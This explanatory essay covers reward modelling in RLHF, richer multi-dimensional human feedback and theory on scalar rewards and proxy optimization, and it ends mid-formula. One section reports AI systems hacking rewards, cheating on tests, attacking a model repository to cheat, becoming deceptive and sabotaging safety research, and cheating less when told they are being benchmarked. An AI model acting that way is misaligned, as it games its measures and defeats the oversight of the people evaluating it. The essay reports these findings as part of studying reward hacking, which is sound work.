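# Richer and Single-Score Human Feedback for Training AI Systems

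## How human approval becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number that measures how well the system did, and the system learns by trial and error to get more of it. This works well for a game with a score but poorly for an assistant, because nobody knows how to write "answered a stranger's question well" as a formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to two research groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring the goal from comparisons between behaviours. Researchers applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, later to language models that summarise text, and by 2022 to general-purpose assistants.

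Some tasks have an answer that a computer can check, such as a sum or a program that must pass tests, and developers can reward those directly. For much of the rest, they use human preferences. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which poem is better or which tone is kinder. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) still call RLHF and related methods central to steering large models.

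Most training on human feedback reduces a person's reaction to a response to a single number. A rater may find an answer accurate, a bit smug and too long, but the training process records only that the rater preferred it to another answer. Judging whether training on more of that reaction would produce better systems first requires understanding how the standard method uses this preference.

### From a comparison to a score

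Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence explanation of why ice floats, and the model produces two answers. Answer A is correct and two sentences long, but dull. Answer B is funny, but it runs to five sentences and gets the density of ice wrong. A rater reads both and picks A.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a model whose training method became the usual reference point. The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses from best to worst. Ranking nine responses produces 36 judgements of the form "A over B", one for each pair.

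The team used these pairs to fit a reward model: a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a scalar reward, a single number for how good the response is. No rater ever supplied such a number. It comes out of the comparisons by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that ties the probability of preferring A to the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

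Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, it is about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Fitting uses this formula in reverse, inferring scores from the raters' choices. Suppose the reward model initially gives jokes high scores, so A gets 0.2 and B gets 1.2. It then predicts only a 27% chance that the rater picks A. The rater did pick A, so the loss for that pair is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability, $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the network to raise A's score and lower B's. If A had already been 1 point ahead, the loss would have been about 0.31 and the adjustment much smaller. Over many thousands of pairs, the network learns scores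 that reproduce the raters' choices as well as it can.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change any prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

One test of the resulting scores split the contractors into groups. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors they had not learned from 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a contractor's choice roughly as well as another contractor would have.

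### From a score to a changed model

The raters take no part in the next stage. The model in training, called the policy, writes a new answer about ice, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, in steps small enough to keep the training stable. Ouyang and colleagues ran this on about 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. Much of the method's appeal is that a reward model trained on a limited number of human judgements can score any number of new responses.

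It is also where the trouble can start, since the policy may drift towards responses unlike anything the raters compared, where the reward model is guessing. The team therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the current policy $\pi$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, divided by the probability that the model would have done so before reinforcement learning began. If training has made an answer ten times more likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 (an illustrative value) the answer loses 0.23 points. Its score from the reward model must be higher than 0.23 to outweigh this penalty.

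Training on a single score worked very well, and richer feedback has to beat this strong baseline. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the rate of invented facts fell from 41% to 21%, although the team had not trained a separate score for invention. Raters disliked invented facts and ranked answers accordingly, and a single score based on those rankings was enough to halve the rate. Bias did not improve significantly on either of the two datasets used to measure it.

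The InstructGPT team also collected richer feedback than rankings. Contractors graded overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response invented facts, obeyed an explicit constraint or gave harmful advice. The team used these labels to evaluate its models, but trained the reward model only on the rankings.

So each contractor had to weigh one quality against another mentally, under instructions that changed during the project. When qualities conflicted, for instance because a user had asked for something harmful, contractors put helpfulness first while producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues say the evaluation priorities were the ones they really cared about. Because the contractors' judgments were recorded only as rankings, nobody can later reweight the training data to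 match those priorities.

### When the score and the goal come apart

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the designers wanted to measure, or while making it worse. Rogero (2026) describes an early case in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A human observer judged a simulated claw's attempts to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp from the observer's viewpoint, so approval rose even though the ball hadn't moved.

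A more recent case involved a reward for style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that the company had built a reward signal to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", and the harmless habit then spread to responses outside that setting. Advocates of richer feedback want more separate scores for separate qualities, as the Nerdy reward was, but each added score is another thing a policy can exploit.

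The risks grew in 2026 because the systems now act as well as talk. In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. Rogero also cites research at Anthropic in which a model that had learned to reward hack became much more prone to deception and to sabotaging safety research. RLHF removed that behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

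Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often agents cheat in 25 ordinary work scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1%.

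In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong author peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When one added sentence stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is a reason not to treat a low rate on a recognisable test as proof that the problem is fixed.

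Most of these agent cases involve automatic tests, and richer human ratings would not have prevented them. But a reward model is also an automatic grader, and Rogero presents evidence that more capable models find more sophisticated ways around graders.

### What "richer" can mean

People who call for "richer feedback" mean at least four different things by it, and the two answers about ice are enough to distinguish them.

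A rater could score several qualities separately. Answer A might get 9 out of 10 for correctness, 10 for following the length limit and 2 for humour, while B gets 4, 2 and 8. Each quality is an evaluative dimension, and the list of scores is the response's reward profile. The profile records that B was funnier, which is lost if the rater only picks A.

Feedback can also apply to specific parts of a response. In the standard method, the reward model gives the whole response one score, so the mistake about density counts against every sentence of B. If a rater marks the faulty sentence, training can discourage it without also discouraging the joke next to it.

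A rater can also write a critique, such as "Funny, but ice is less dense than water, so fix the third sentence and cut the last two." This explains the rater's judgment and gives most of the correction, but the training method then has the difficult task of turning the text into an update to the model.

Feedback can also come from reactions that the rater does not consciously report, such as a widening pupil, a faster heartbeat or a change in the brain's electrical activity. Once the sensors are on, recording these reactions requires no extra effort from the rater, but they have no labels, so someone has to work out what they mean.

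The four overlap in practice, since a critique can name several qualities and quote the phrase at fault. Each differs from having more data. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, but all 36 go towards placing the answers on one scale. Making the scale finer doesn't add a dimension either. Raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude could mark how strongly they preferred an answer on eight levels, all on a single scale.

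Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF broadly enough to include corrections, advice on what to do, natural language and implicit feedback. In practice, Lambert reports, almost everyone trains on pairwise choices and keeps any ratings as supplementary data. Lambert also says that labels on parts of a response and written critiques give a richer signal but are harder to collect and rarely used extensively.

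### The proposal to read approval from the brain

In the blog post *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, the philosopher Robert Long (2021) explained fairly clearly the idea of adding brain measurements to this pipeline. He asked how devices that record brain activity might help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and credited most of the ideas to conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Some people already had grander hopes for such devices, including Elon Musk, who wanted to merge people with AI. Earlier that year, the pseudonymous writer niplav had argued that nobody had properly explained how brain-computer interfaces would lead to AI going well. Long set merging aside and considered a more modest use, in which the device only records brain activity.

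Some alignment proposals rely on a human judge, who might rule on a debate between two AI systems or approve the work of a single one. Long suggested that if the judge wore a brain-recording device, training could draw on how the judge thinks and feels about an answer as well as on the verdict. He thought non-invasive equipment might be enough, and that even toy experiments could teach researchers a lot. For such experiments, he named electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to measure changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface.

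Long was candid about the gaps. Brain signals do not come marked "approves" or "is annoyed", so someone would have to ground them, by training a model to translate recordings into sentiments, and human reactions are complicated enough to make that hard. He left open whether the result would be much better than asking people to rate things from 1 to 10. He also noted that facial expression, pupil size, heart rate and skin conductance carry information about reactions without any brain recording, and that the safety researchers he had spoken to knew of no work using them. One reason was that research on language alone was cheaper and looked more promising. (Outside the safety community, researchers had trained agents on brain signals, and Kaufmann and colleagues point to a separate survey of that work.)

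Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher particularly interested in neuroscience, replied in the comments that a brain-computer interface might turn Long's richer approval signal into a list of scores. An answer could rate 4 out of 10 on approval, 6 on cringe, 1 on grossness, 7 on humour and 2 on excitement. He thought that these reactions are definitely present in the brain, but that people cannot report them because nobody can introspect along 15 or so axes at once.

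Byrnes doubted whether the recordings would work, because several of the brain regions he had in mind, including the insula and the amygdala, are fairly deep. He wondered whether skin conductance and fleeting facial expressions might work better. A follow-up question in the thread was whether to ground the readings by calibrating on a person's signal for cringe, then disgust, then humour, matching each to stimuli and to what the person reports. Byrnes thought that sounded about right in practice. He wrote that he had no opinion on whether using 15 axes in place of plain approval would help with alignment.

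## What a single score can express and what it leaves out

Byrnes left open whether 15 axes would beat plain approval. That question has two parts: whether a single number can represent what people want, and whether it is a good signal to learn from. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) note that a reward both defines the task and supplies the "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it. A score can define the task perfectly but be a poor guide to learning it, just as a teacher with flawless judgment gives a student little help by writing only a grade on an essay.

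### When preferences fit one number

The case for a single number rests on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem about preferences between options that may involve chance. The theorem suits language models because they generate answers partly at random, so choosing a policy means choosing a probability distribution over possible answers.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains four conditions on a person's preferences. Completeness means that the person can compare any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence means that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. Continuity means that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is as good to them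 as getting B for certain.

The number comes from continuity. We can assign the best answer a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If a rater is indifferent between answer B and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best answer and a 70% chance of the worst, B has a utility of 0.3. Independence then ensures that the utility of any gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary.

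A rater can weigh accuracy, humour and length however she likes, and if her choices meet the four conditions, a single number captures them all. So the fact that people have many values is not, by itself, an argument against a scalar reward.

A better objection is that real preferences violate the theorem's conditions. Lambert says RLHF relies on the theorem to justify fitting a scalar, yet thinks essentially none of its conditions hold there. Preferences change during labelling, depend on how the choice is framed, and can be circular when the options are complex. Completeness is also doubtful. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that reducing every goal to a reward rules out goals with incomparable parts, and Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as a possible example.

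Separate scores would fix only part of this. A rating for humour can drift and depend on framing, just as an overall rating can. A reward profile lets a rater avoid comparing two qualities, but training still has to favour some responses over others. Which ones it favours will depend on how somebody weighs those qualities against each other.

### The dispute over scalar reward

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. In 2021 he, David Silver and two colleagues went further in the paper "Reward is enough", arguing that maximizing reward could account for intelligence and all its abilities. They imagined an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do well, it might have to learn about tides, build tools and persuade people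 to help. They acknowledged that goals can have several parts, but thought a single number could represent a weighted combination of them.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that the pebble collector looked a lot like the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They agreed that a single reward could be enough for some abilities, such as imitation. But they argued that a list of rewards is more general, since a single reward is a list of length one, and that weighted sums of rewards miss some good compromises.

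A weighted sum can fail to select the answer a user wants. Suppose three answers score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for correctness and humour, and the user wants some of both. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced answer always scores 4 and one of the other two always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced answer. Rating each answer by the lower of its two scores also produces a single number, and it does select the balanced answer, which gets 4 while the others get 0. The example is therefore an argument against weighted sums, which a reward model trained on overall verdicts doesn't have to use.

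Vamplew and colleagues also cite strict priorities, such as "correctness first, humour only to break ties", which no scalar can represent in general. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, multiplying correctness by 11 and adding humour ranks any two answers correctly. But when outcomes are uncertain, a system that maximises the expected value of this score will break the strict priority by taking up to a 9% risk of losing a point of correctness to gain one point of humour.

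A different limit appears when the reward arrives in pieces. Most theory assumes a Markov reward, one that depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a policy writes two paragraphs, and a grader scores each without seeing the other. The user accepts British or American spelling as long as both paragraphs match. Let the British versions earn $b_1$ and $b_2$ and the American versions $a_1$ and $a_2$. Then

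$$(b_1 + b_2) + (a_1 + a_2) = (b_1 + a_2) + (a_1 + b_2)$$

The left side adds the totals of the two consistent answers, and the right side adds those of the two mixed ones. Since the sides are equal, the consistent answers can't both score higher than both mixed ones. Abel and colleagues give a counterexample with the same structure, and another in which the task is to always move in the same direction on a grid. They also sampled random tasks in small simulated environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, they found some that no Markov reward could express.

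Showing the grader more can solve this problem. Bowling and colleagues prove that the four conditions are enough if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. A reward that depends only on the latest step needs a fifth condition. Adding the same first step to any two histories must multiply the difference in their value by a factor that doesn't depend on the histories. The spelling task violates this condition because the better spelling for the second paragraph depends on the first. The problem hardly affects InstructGPT's reward model, which read the whole response. It would affect a method that scored each sentence in isolation, even though that feedback is in one sense richer.

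Goals about a policy's average behaviour are harder to express as a single reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a goal built from several rewards reduces to one Markov reward only if it is equivalent to a fixed linear weighting of them. Except in degenerate cases, one Markov reward therefore cannot express the goal of maximizing the lowest of several averages, or of maximizing one average while keeping another above a threshold.

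Suppose a developer wants the funniest policy whose answers average at least 5 for correctness. Policy A averages 6 for correctness and 3 for humour. Policy B averages 4 for correctness and 8 for humour, so it falls below the minimum and the developer prefers A. Now suppose A and B are each mixed equally with policy C, which averages 8 for correctness and 0 for humour. The mixture with A averages 7 for correctness and 1.5 for humour, and the mixture with B averages 6 and 4. Both meet the minimum, so the developer now prefers the mixture with B. This reversal violates independence, and no single score averaged over responses can reproduce it. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal and conclude that such goals fall outside the conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds.

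Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank every pair of policies correctly, including bad ones. A weaker test would only require the reward to make one chosen policy the best, and some Markov reward can do that for any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation. They prefer the stricter test because training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect ones matters, and this reasoning seems right for language models.

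The theory shows that a single score must depend on the whole response, and that some targets for average behaviour need separate measurements. It does not show that a single score is too poor to describe a good response. Vamplew and colleagues add that priorities change, which is a reason to keep separate scores even where a single score would work. A developer who has kept them can reweight them and explain which trade-off led to a bad outcome, which the InstructGPT team's rankings did not allow.

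### What happens when the score omits something

The theorem people cite most often in favour of adding dimensions comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The paper describes the world by $L$ attributes. Raising any attribute increases true utility but uses more of a fixed supply of resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. A designer gives an AI system a proxy score that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and the system keeps raising that score as far as it can.

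If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase a measured attribute, and get a higher score.

This may still leave people better off, so the main theorem also requires compactness. For any level of utility, the states that are within budget and have at least that much utility must form a bounded region that includes its edges. Roughly, changing the state far enough in any direction must either exceed the budget or bring utility below that level.

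The proof starts with any level of utility, however low. Compactness guarantees that, among the feasible states at or above this level, one has the highest proxy score. Shifting a small amount of resources in that state from an omitted attribute to a measured one raises the proxy score, so the new state must lie below the chosen level. A system that pushes the proxy score towards its maximum will therefore also end up below that level, provided the omitted attribute's minimum value is low enough. Since the level was arbitrary, true utility has no guaranteed minimum.

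Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses an example small enough to work through by hand. There are two attributes, $x$ and $y$, and true utility is $x + y$. They share a budget:

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

Each extra point of an attribute doubles the resources that attribute requires. Let $x$ be how helpful an assistant seems and $y$ its effect on the user's long-term well-being. Suppose the system starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6. The table shows where it ends up under different proxy scores.

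| Proxy score | Floor for $y$ | Final $x$ | Final $y$ | True utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $x$ only | 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| $x$ only | −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |
| $x$ only | −100 | 4.32 | −100 | −95.68 |
| $x$ and $y$, weighted 99 to 1 | −100 | 4.31 | −2.32 | 1.99 |
| $x$ and $y$, weighted 9 to 1 | −100 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| $x$ and $y$, weighted 3 to 1 | −100 | 3.91 | 2.32 | 6.23 |
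| $x$ and $y$, weighted equally | −100 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

When the proxy score ignores $y$, lowering the floor from 0 to −10 lets the system gain less than a tenth of a point of $x$, while the user loses ten points of $y$. The system makes this trade because its score doesn't include the loss. Including $y$ with only 1% of the weight prevents the collapse. But the weights still matter a lot, because at 9 to 1 the user ends up worse off than at the start.

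The theorem applies to any proxy that leaves out at least one valued attribute, even a proxy with many dimensions. Going from one score to 15 gives no protection if a sixteenth quality matters, competes for the same budget and can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender that has four valued attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. True utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two they put in the proxy.

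The theorem is about which attributes the proxy covers, not whether feedback comes as one score or several. The proxy is a single number however many attributes go into it, and it would be safe if it covered everything in the right proportions. An overall verdict can cover qualities that have no score of their own, as InstructGPT's rankings did with invented facts. Replacing that verdict with five named ratings could therefore leave out something it had included, so it would be wise to keep both.

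*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy can reward every valued attribute and still fail because it trades them off wrongly. Such a proxy leads to a state where no attribute can rise without another falling. If people would hate one of these states, some proxy of this kind leads to it. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The paper proves only that such proxies exist and does not address how likely training is to produce one.

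Neth doubts that compactness is the right condition. It is too weak to show that optimizing a proxy makes things worse, because the floor may be high. With a floor of 0 and a start at (2, 2), for example, maximizing $x$ alone raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, even though proxies can fail there too. Neth suggests a simpler condition, that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today. Optimizing the proxy then eventually does harm, though the harm may be limited. This condition is more plausible in real cases, and it makes the argument for watching omitted qualities more robust, though less dramatic.

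Both versions assume that optimization keeps going. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a system can safely raise a suitable proxy if it leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, and that people can also avoid the collapse by updating the proxy as conditions change. RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model has a similar purpose to the first remedy, but it limits changes in wording, which are only loosely related to changes in the things people value. Neth objects that choosing the right proxy updates requires measuring the attributes that were too hard to measure in the first place.

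### How much a judgement can teach

Even a single score that perfectly expresses what people want can be slow to learn from if it gives the learner little information. Abel and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid with two different rewards. One was the usual +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into a fire. They computed the other from a description of acceptable behaviour, and the agent learned to behave acceptably much faster with it. The second reward had an advantage because it had knowledge of the right behaviour built in, but both rewards were single numbers.

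Bits roughly measure how much information feedback carries. A choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit, as much as a fair coin flip. Feedback with $m$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 m$ bits, so $K$ ratings on an $m$-point scale carry at most $K \log_2 m$ bits.

| What the rater reports | Maximum information |
|---|---:|
| Which of two answers is better | 1 bit |
| Preference between two answers, on eight levels | 3 bits |
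| One grade from 1 to 7 and eleven yes-no answers | 13.8 bits |
| Five ratings from 1 to 10 | 16.6 bits |
| A ranking of nine answers | 18.5 bits |
| Fifteen ratings from 1 to 10 | 49.8 bits |

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, but many follow from others, so it holds at most 18.5 bits, or about 2 bits per answer. The grades and yes-no labels that the InstructGPT team kept for evaluation could hold almost 14 bits per answer. In theory, then, the team trained on the smaller part of the information its contractors could report. The usual practice of reducing graded preferences to chosen and rejected before training cuts a possible 3 bits to 1.

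Real ratings carry much less information than these maximums. A yes-no label carries little when the answer is nearly always the same, so if 2% of responses contain harmful advice, a label for it carries about 0.14 bits on average. Noise reduces the information further. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so if each answer in a pair was equally likely to win, one contractor's choice carried only about 0.15 bits about another's. Ratings on many scales would also be noisy, perhaps more so if Byrnes is right that nobody can introspect along 15 axes at once.

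Correlation lowers the figure further. The information in two ratings is the information in the first plus whatever the second adds once the first is known:

$$H(D_1, D_2) = H(D_1) + H(D_2 \mid D_1)$$

If raters who like an answer give it high marks for everything, the second term is close to zero, and a form with 15 questions takes longer than a single question but collects little more information. The information also has to be useful. A sensor that records a thousand numbers a second can carry a huge amount of information, but almost none of it may be about approval. Even useful information can be lost when training turns the scores into an update.

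Collecting more single-score feedback can make up for how little information each rating carries. One comparison shows only which answer won, but many comparisons together also show by how much. Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time, which in the Bradley-Terry model means that A is 1 point better. The standard error of the observed share is about 4.4 percentage points after 100 independent comparisons and 0.44 after 10,000. This works because raters are inconsistent. If every rater always chose A, comparing the two directly would never reveal whether A was slightly better or far better.

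A reward model pools evidence from different prompts, so in practice nobody needs 10,000 judgements of one pair. If the aim is to learn one fixed standard of overall quality, richer ratings therefore mainly reduce the amount of data needed. They are worth collecting only if a minute of a rater's time spent on them improves the reward model more than a minute spent on extra comparisons, and we can't tell that from the maximum number of bits a rating can carry.

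More comparisons would not recover everything, though. Suppose half the raters care only about correctness and half only about humour, and they split evenly between a correct, dull answer and a funny, wrong one. The reward model learns to score the two answers equally, just as it would if the raters could not tell them apart and had guessed. Manning's *The Nature of Preferences*, a publisher's summary of a chapter by Lambert, warns that low agreement between raters can mask genuine differences in what they value. More anonymous verdicts would only make the tie more certain, but separate ratings for correctness and humour would show what the raters disagreed about.

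## Which dimensions human judgement has

Researchers must decide which qualities to rate before they can collect separate ratings. Most teams have written their own list, but researchers can also extract one from records of which answers people preferred, or borrow one from the psychology of emotion. Any of these methods can easily produce a long list, but it is much harder to show that each additional entry measures something the others don't.

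### Lists that designers write

The best-known list is "helpful, honest and harmless", which Anthropic researchers proposed in 2021 as goals for an assistant. Rating forms need more specific dimensions, which reflect what each team wanted its models to do. Open Assistant, a volunteer project, collected scores for quality, creativity and humour. Nvidia's researchers found that data limiting, partly because it had few tasks such as summarising or extracting facts from a document, so they built their own dataset. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes that dataset, which has scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses the same five attributes, with at least three people rating each response.

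*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes MultiPref, in which four people compare each pair of answers on three qualities and then overall. UltraFeedback gives each answer four scores, but *Helpful or Safe?* notes that a version widely used for training reduces them to a single verdict.

| Dataset | What it scores separately | Who does the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | Quality, creativity, humour | Volunteers |
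| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | Three to five paid raters |
| MultiPref | Helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness, overall preference | Two crowdworkers and two domain experts |
| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness, instruction-following | GPT-4 |

A list of dimensions can also consist of faults. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error as present or absent, including factual mistakes, repetition, self-contradiction and refusing a reasonable request. A different group rated the overall quality of the same 900 outputs, so the researchers could check which errors affected the overall score. Six of the ten errors lowered it. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors and misreadings of the request had much less effect. The other four errors each appeared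 in under 1% of outputs, too rarely to tell how much weight people give them.

Annotators can also write new criteria for each prompt instead of using a fixed list, as they did for a test of reward models in *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). The criteria can then suit requests as different as a limerick and a tax calculation, but this takes a lot of work. The annotators were three PhD students, and the team threw out 23% of the examples for invalid criteria, then another 15% for conflicting judgements.

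### Lists extracted from preferences

A designer's list of dimensions can only include those the designer thought of. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tried to recover dimensions from 550,000 comparisons in which people or a GPT model had only picked the better answer. An existing reward model turned each answer into a list of 2,048 numbers, and subtracting the rejected answer's numbers from the preferred answer's gave a vector describing how the two differed. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these vectors vary most, then the one at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction can be used on its own to score answers.

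The team tested the first 100 directions on new comparisons sorted by topic. One direction picked the preferred answer in 96.4% of the humour comparisons, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary single-score model. Another did so in 82.5% of the storytelling comparisons, compared with 66.2% for the single-score model. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the team used the test results to choose the best direction for each topic.

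A fairer test used five labelled examples per topic to weight each method's 100 directions. The PCA directions then averaged 90.0% and the single score 71.4%. But 100 random directions reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from fitting weights to the topic, and PCA added about five points. With a larger model, PCA accounted for more of the gain. It scored 93.1%, the better set of random directions 87.5% and the single score 84.4%.

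A more basic problem with reading these directions as human values is that PCA mostly finds the ways in which answers differ, whether or not the raters cared about them. This is because swapping the winner and loser of a pair changes the sign of the difference vector but leaves the variation that PCA measures almost the same.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) separate how answers differ from which differences raters prefer. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input using only a few features from a fixed set. Here the input is the difference between two answers, the set has 32 features, and about four are active for a typical pair. A language model then looks at examples and gives each feature a name, such as "uses emojis". Finally, a regression on the raters' choices estimates how much each feature changes an answer's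 chance of winning when length is held constant.

The team applied this to seven datasets. On average, the features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance at predicting choices. In one dataset, some raters had explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the predictable preference in six datasets.

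What people want from an answer varies with the dataset. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and hurt it in Anthropic's data. On LMArena, a site where the public votes on chatbot answers, refusing a request cut an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, even though the refused requests were often toxic, whereas Anthropic's raters preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests. Two datasets whose raters received the same instructions still produced different features. In one, the answers came from 21 models and differed in tone and in willingness to answer. In the other, a single model was prompted for four answers with diverse values, and these differed in content.

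A method like this can't discover a preference for something that never varies, and it can miss preferences for things that do vary. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, and they doubt that the text representations they used capture correctness at all. As a result, correctness, the quality that matters most in HelpSteer2, is largely missing from their lists.

A dimension's name can also mislead readers about why raters prefer one answer to another. In one dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The raters leaned left or centre, and the examples suggest that they disliked sustainability advice because it was irrelevant to the user's question.

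The number of features also doesn't measure how many dimensions people have, since the researcher sets it. Movva and colleagues chose 32 because larger sets became redundant without predicting choices much better. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) puts an autoencoder inside a reward model and uses tens of thousands of features, too many for people to interpret by hand. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has language models write principles that would explain the choices, instead of using numerical features. In a comparison by Movva and colleagues, their method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

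### Lists of felt reactions

Psychologists have long argued about how many distinct feelings people have. A traditional answer is two dimensions, pleasantness and arousal. In 2017 Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner had people report their reactions to 2,185 short videos and found 27 kinds of emotion that could be reliably distinguished in the reports. Several of these, including amusement, disgust, awkwardness and excitement, closely match reactions Byrnes wanted to measure. Other researchers study appraisals, the judgements about a situation that give rise to a feeling. In 1985 Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth asked people to recall 15 emotions and found that six appraisals distinguished them, including how certain the situation was and who was responsible for it.

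These studies make it plausible that people have 15 distinct reactions, at least to videos and vivid memories. An explanation of why ice floats probably provokes fewer. Even a real and distinct reaction may not be a reason to prefer an answer.

### How many dimensions are independent

Five scales that always rise and fall together are really one scale. The effective number of dimensions expresses this overlap. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, explains it as the number of uncorrelated dimensions that would produce the same overall pattern of variation. One common way to calculate it uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the correlation matrix, which are the amounts of variation along each principal component:

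$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

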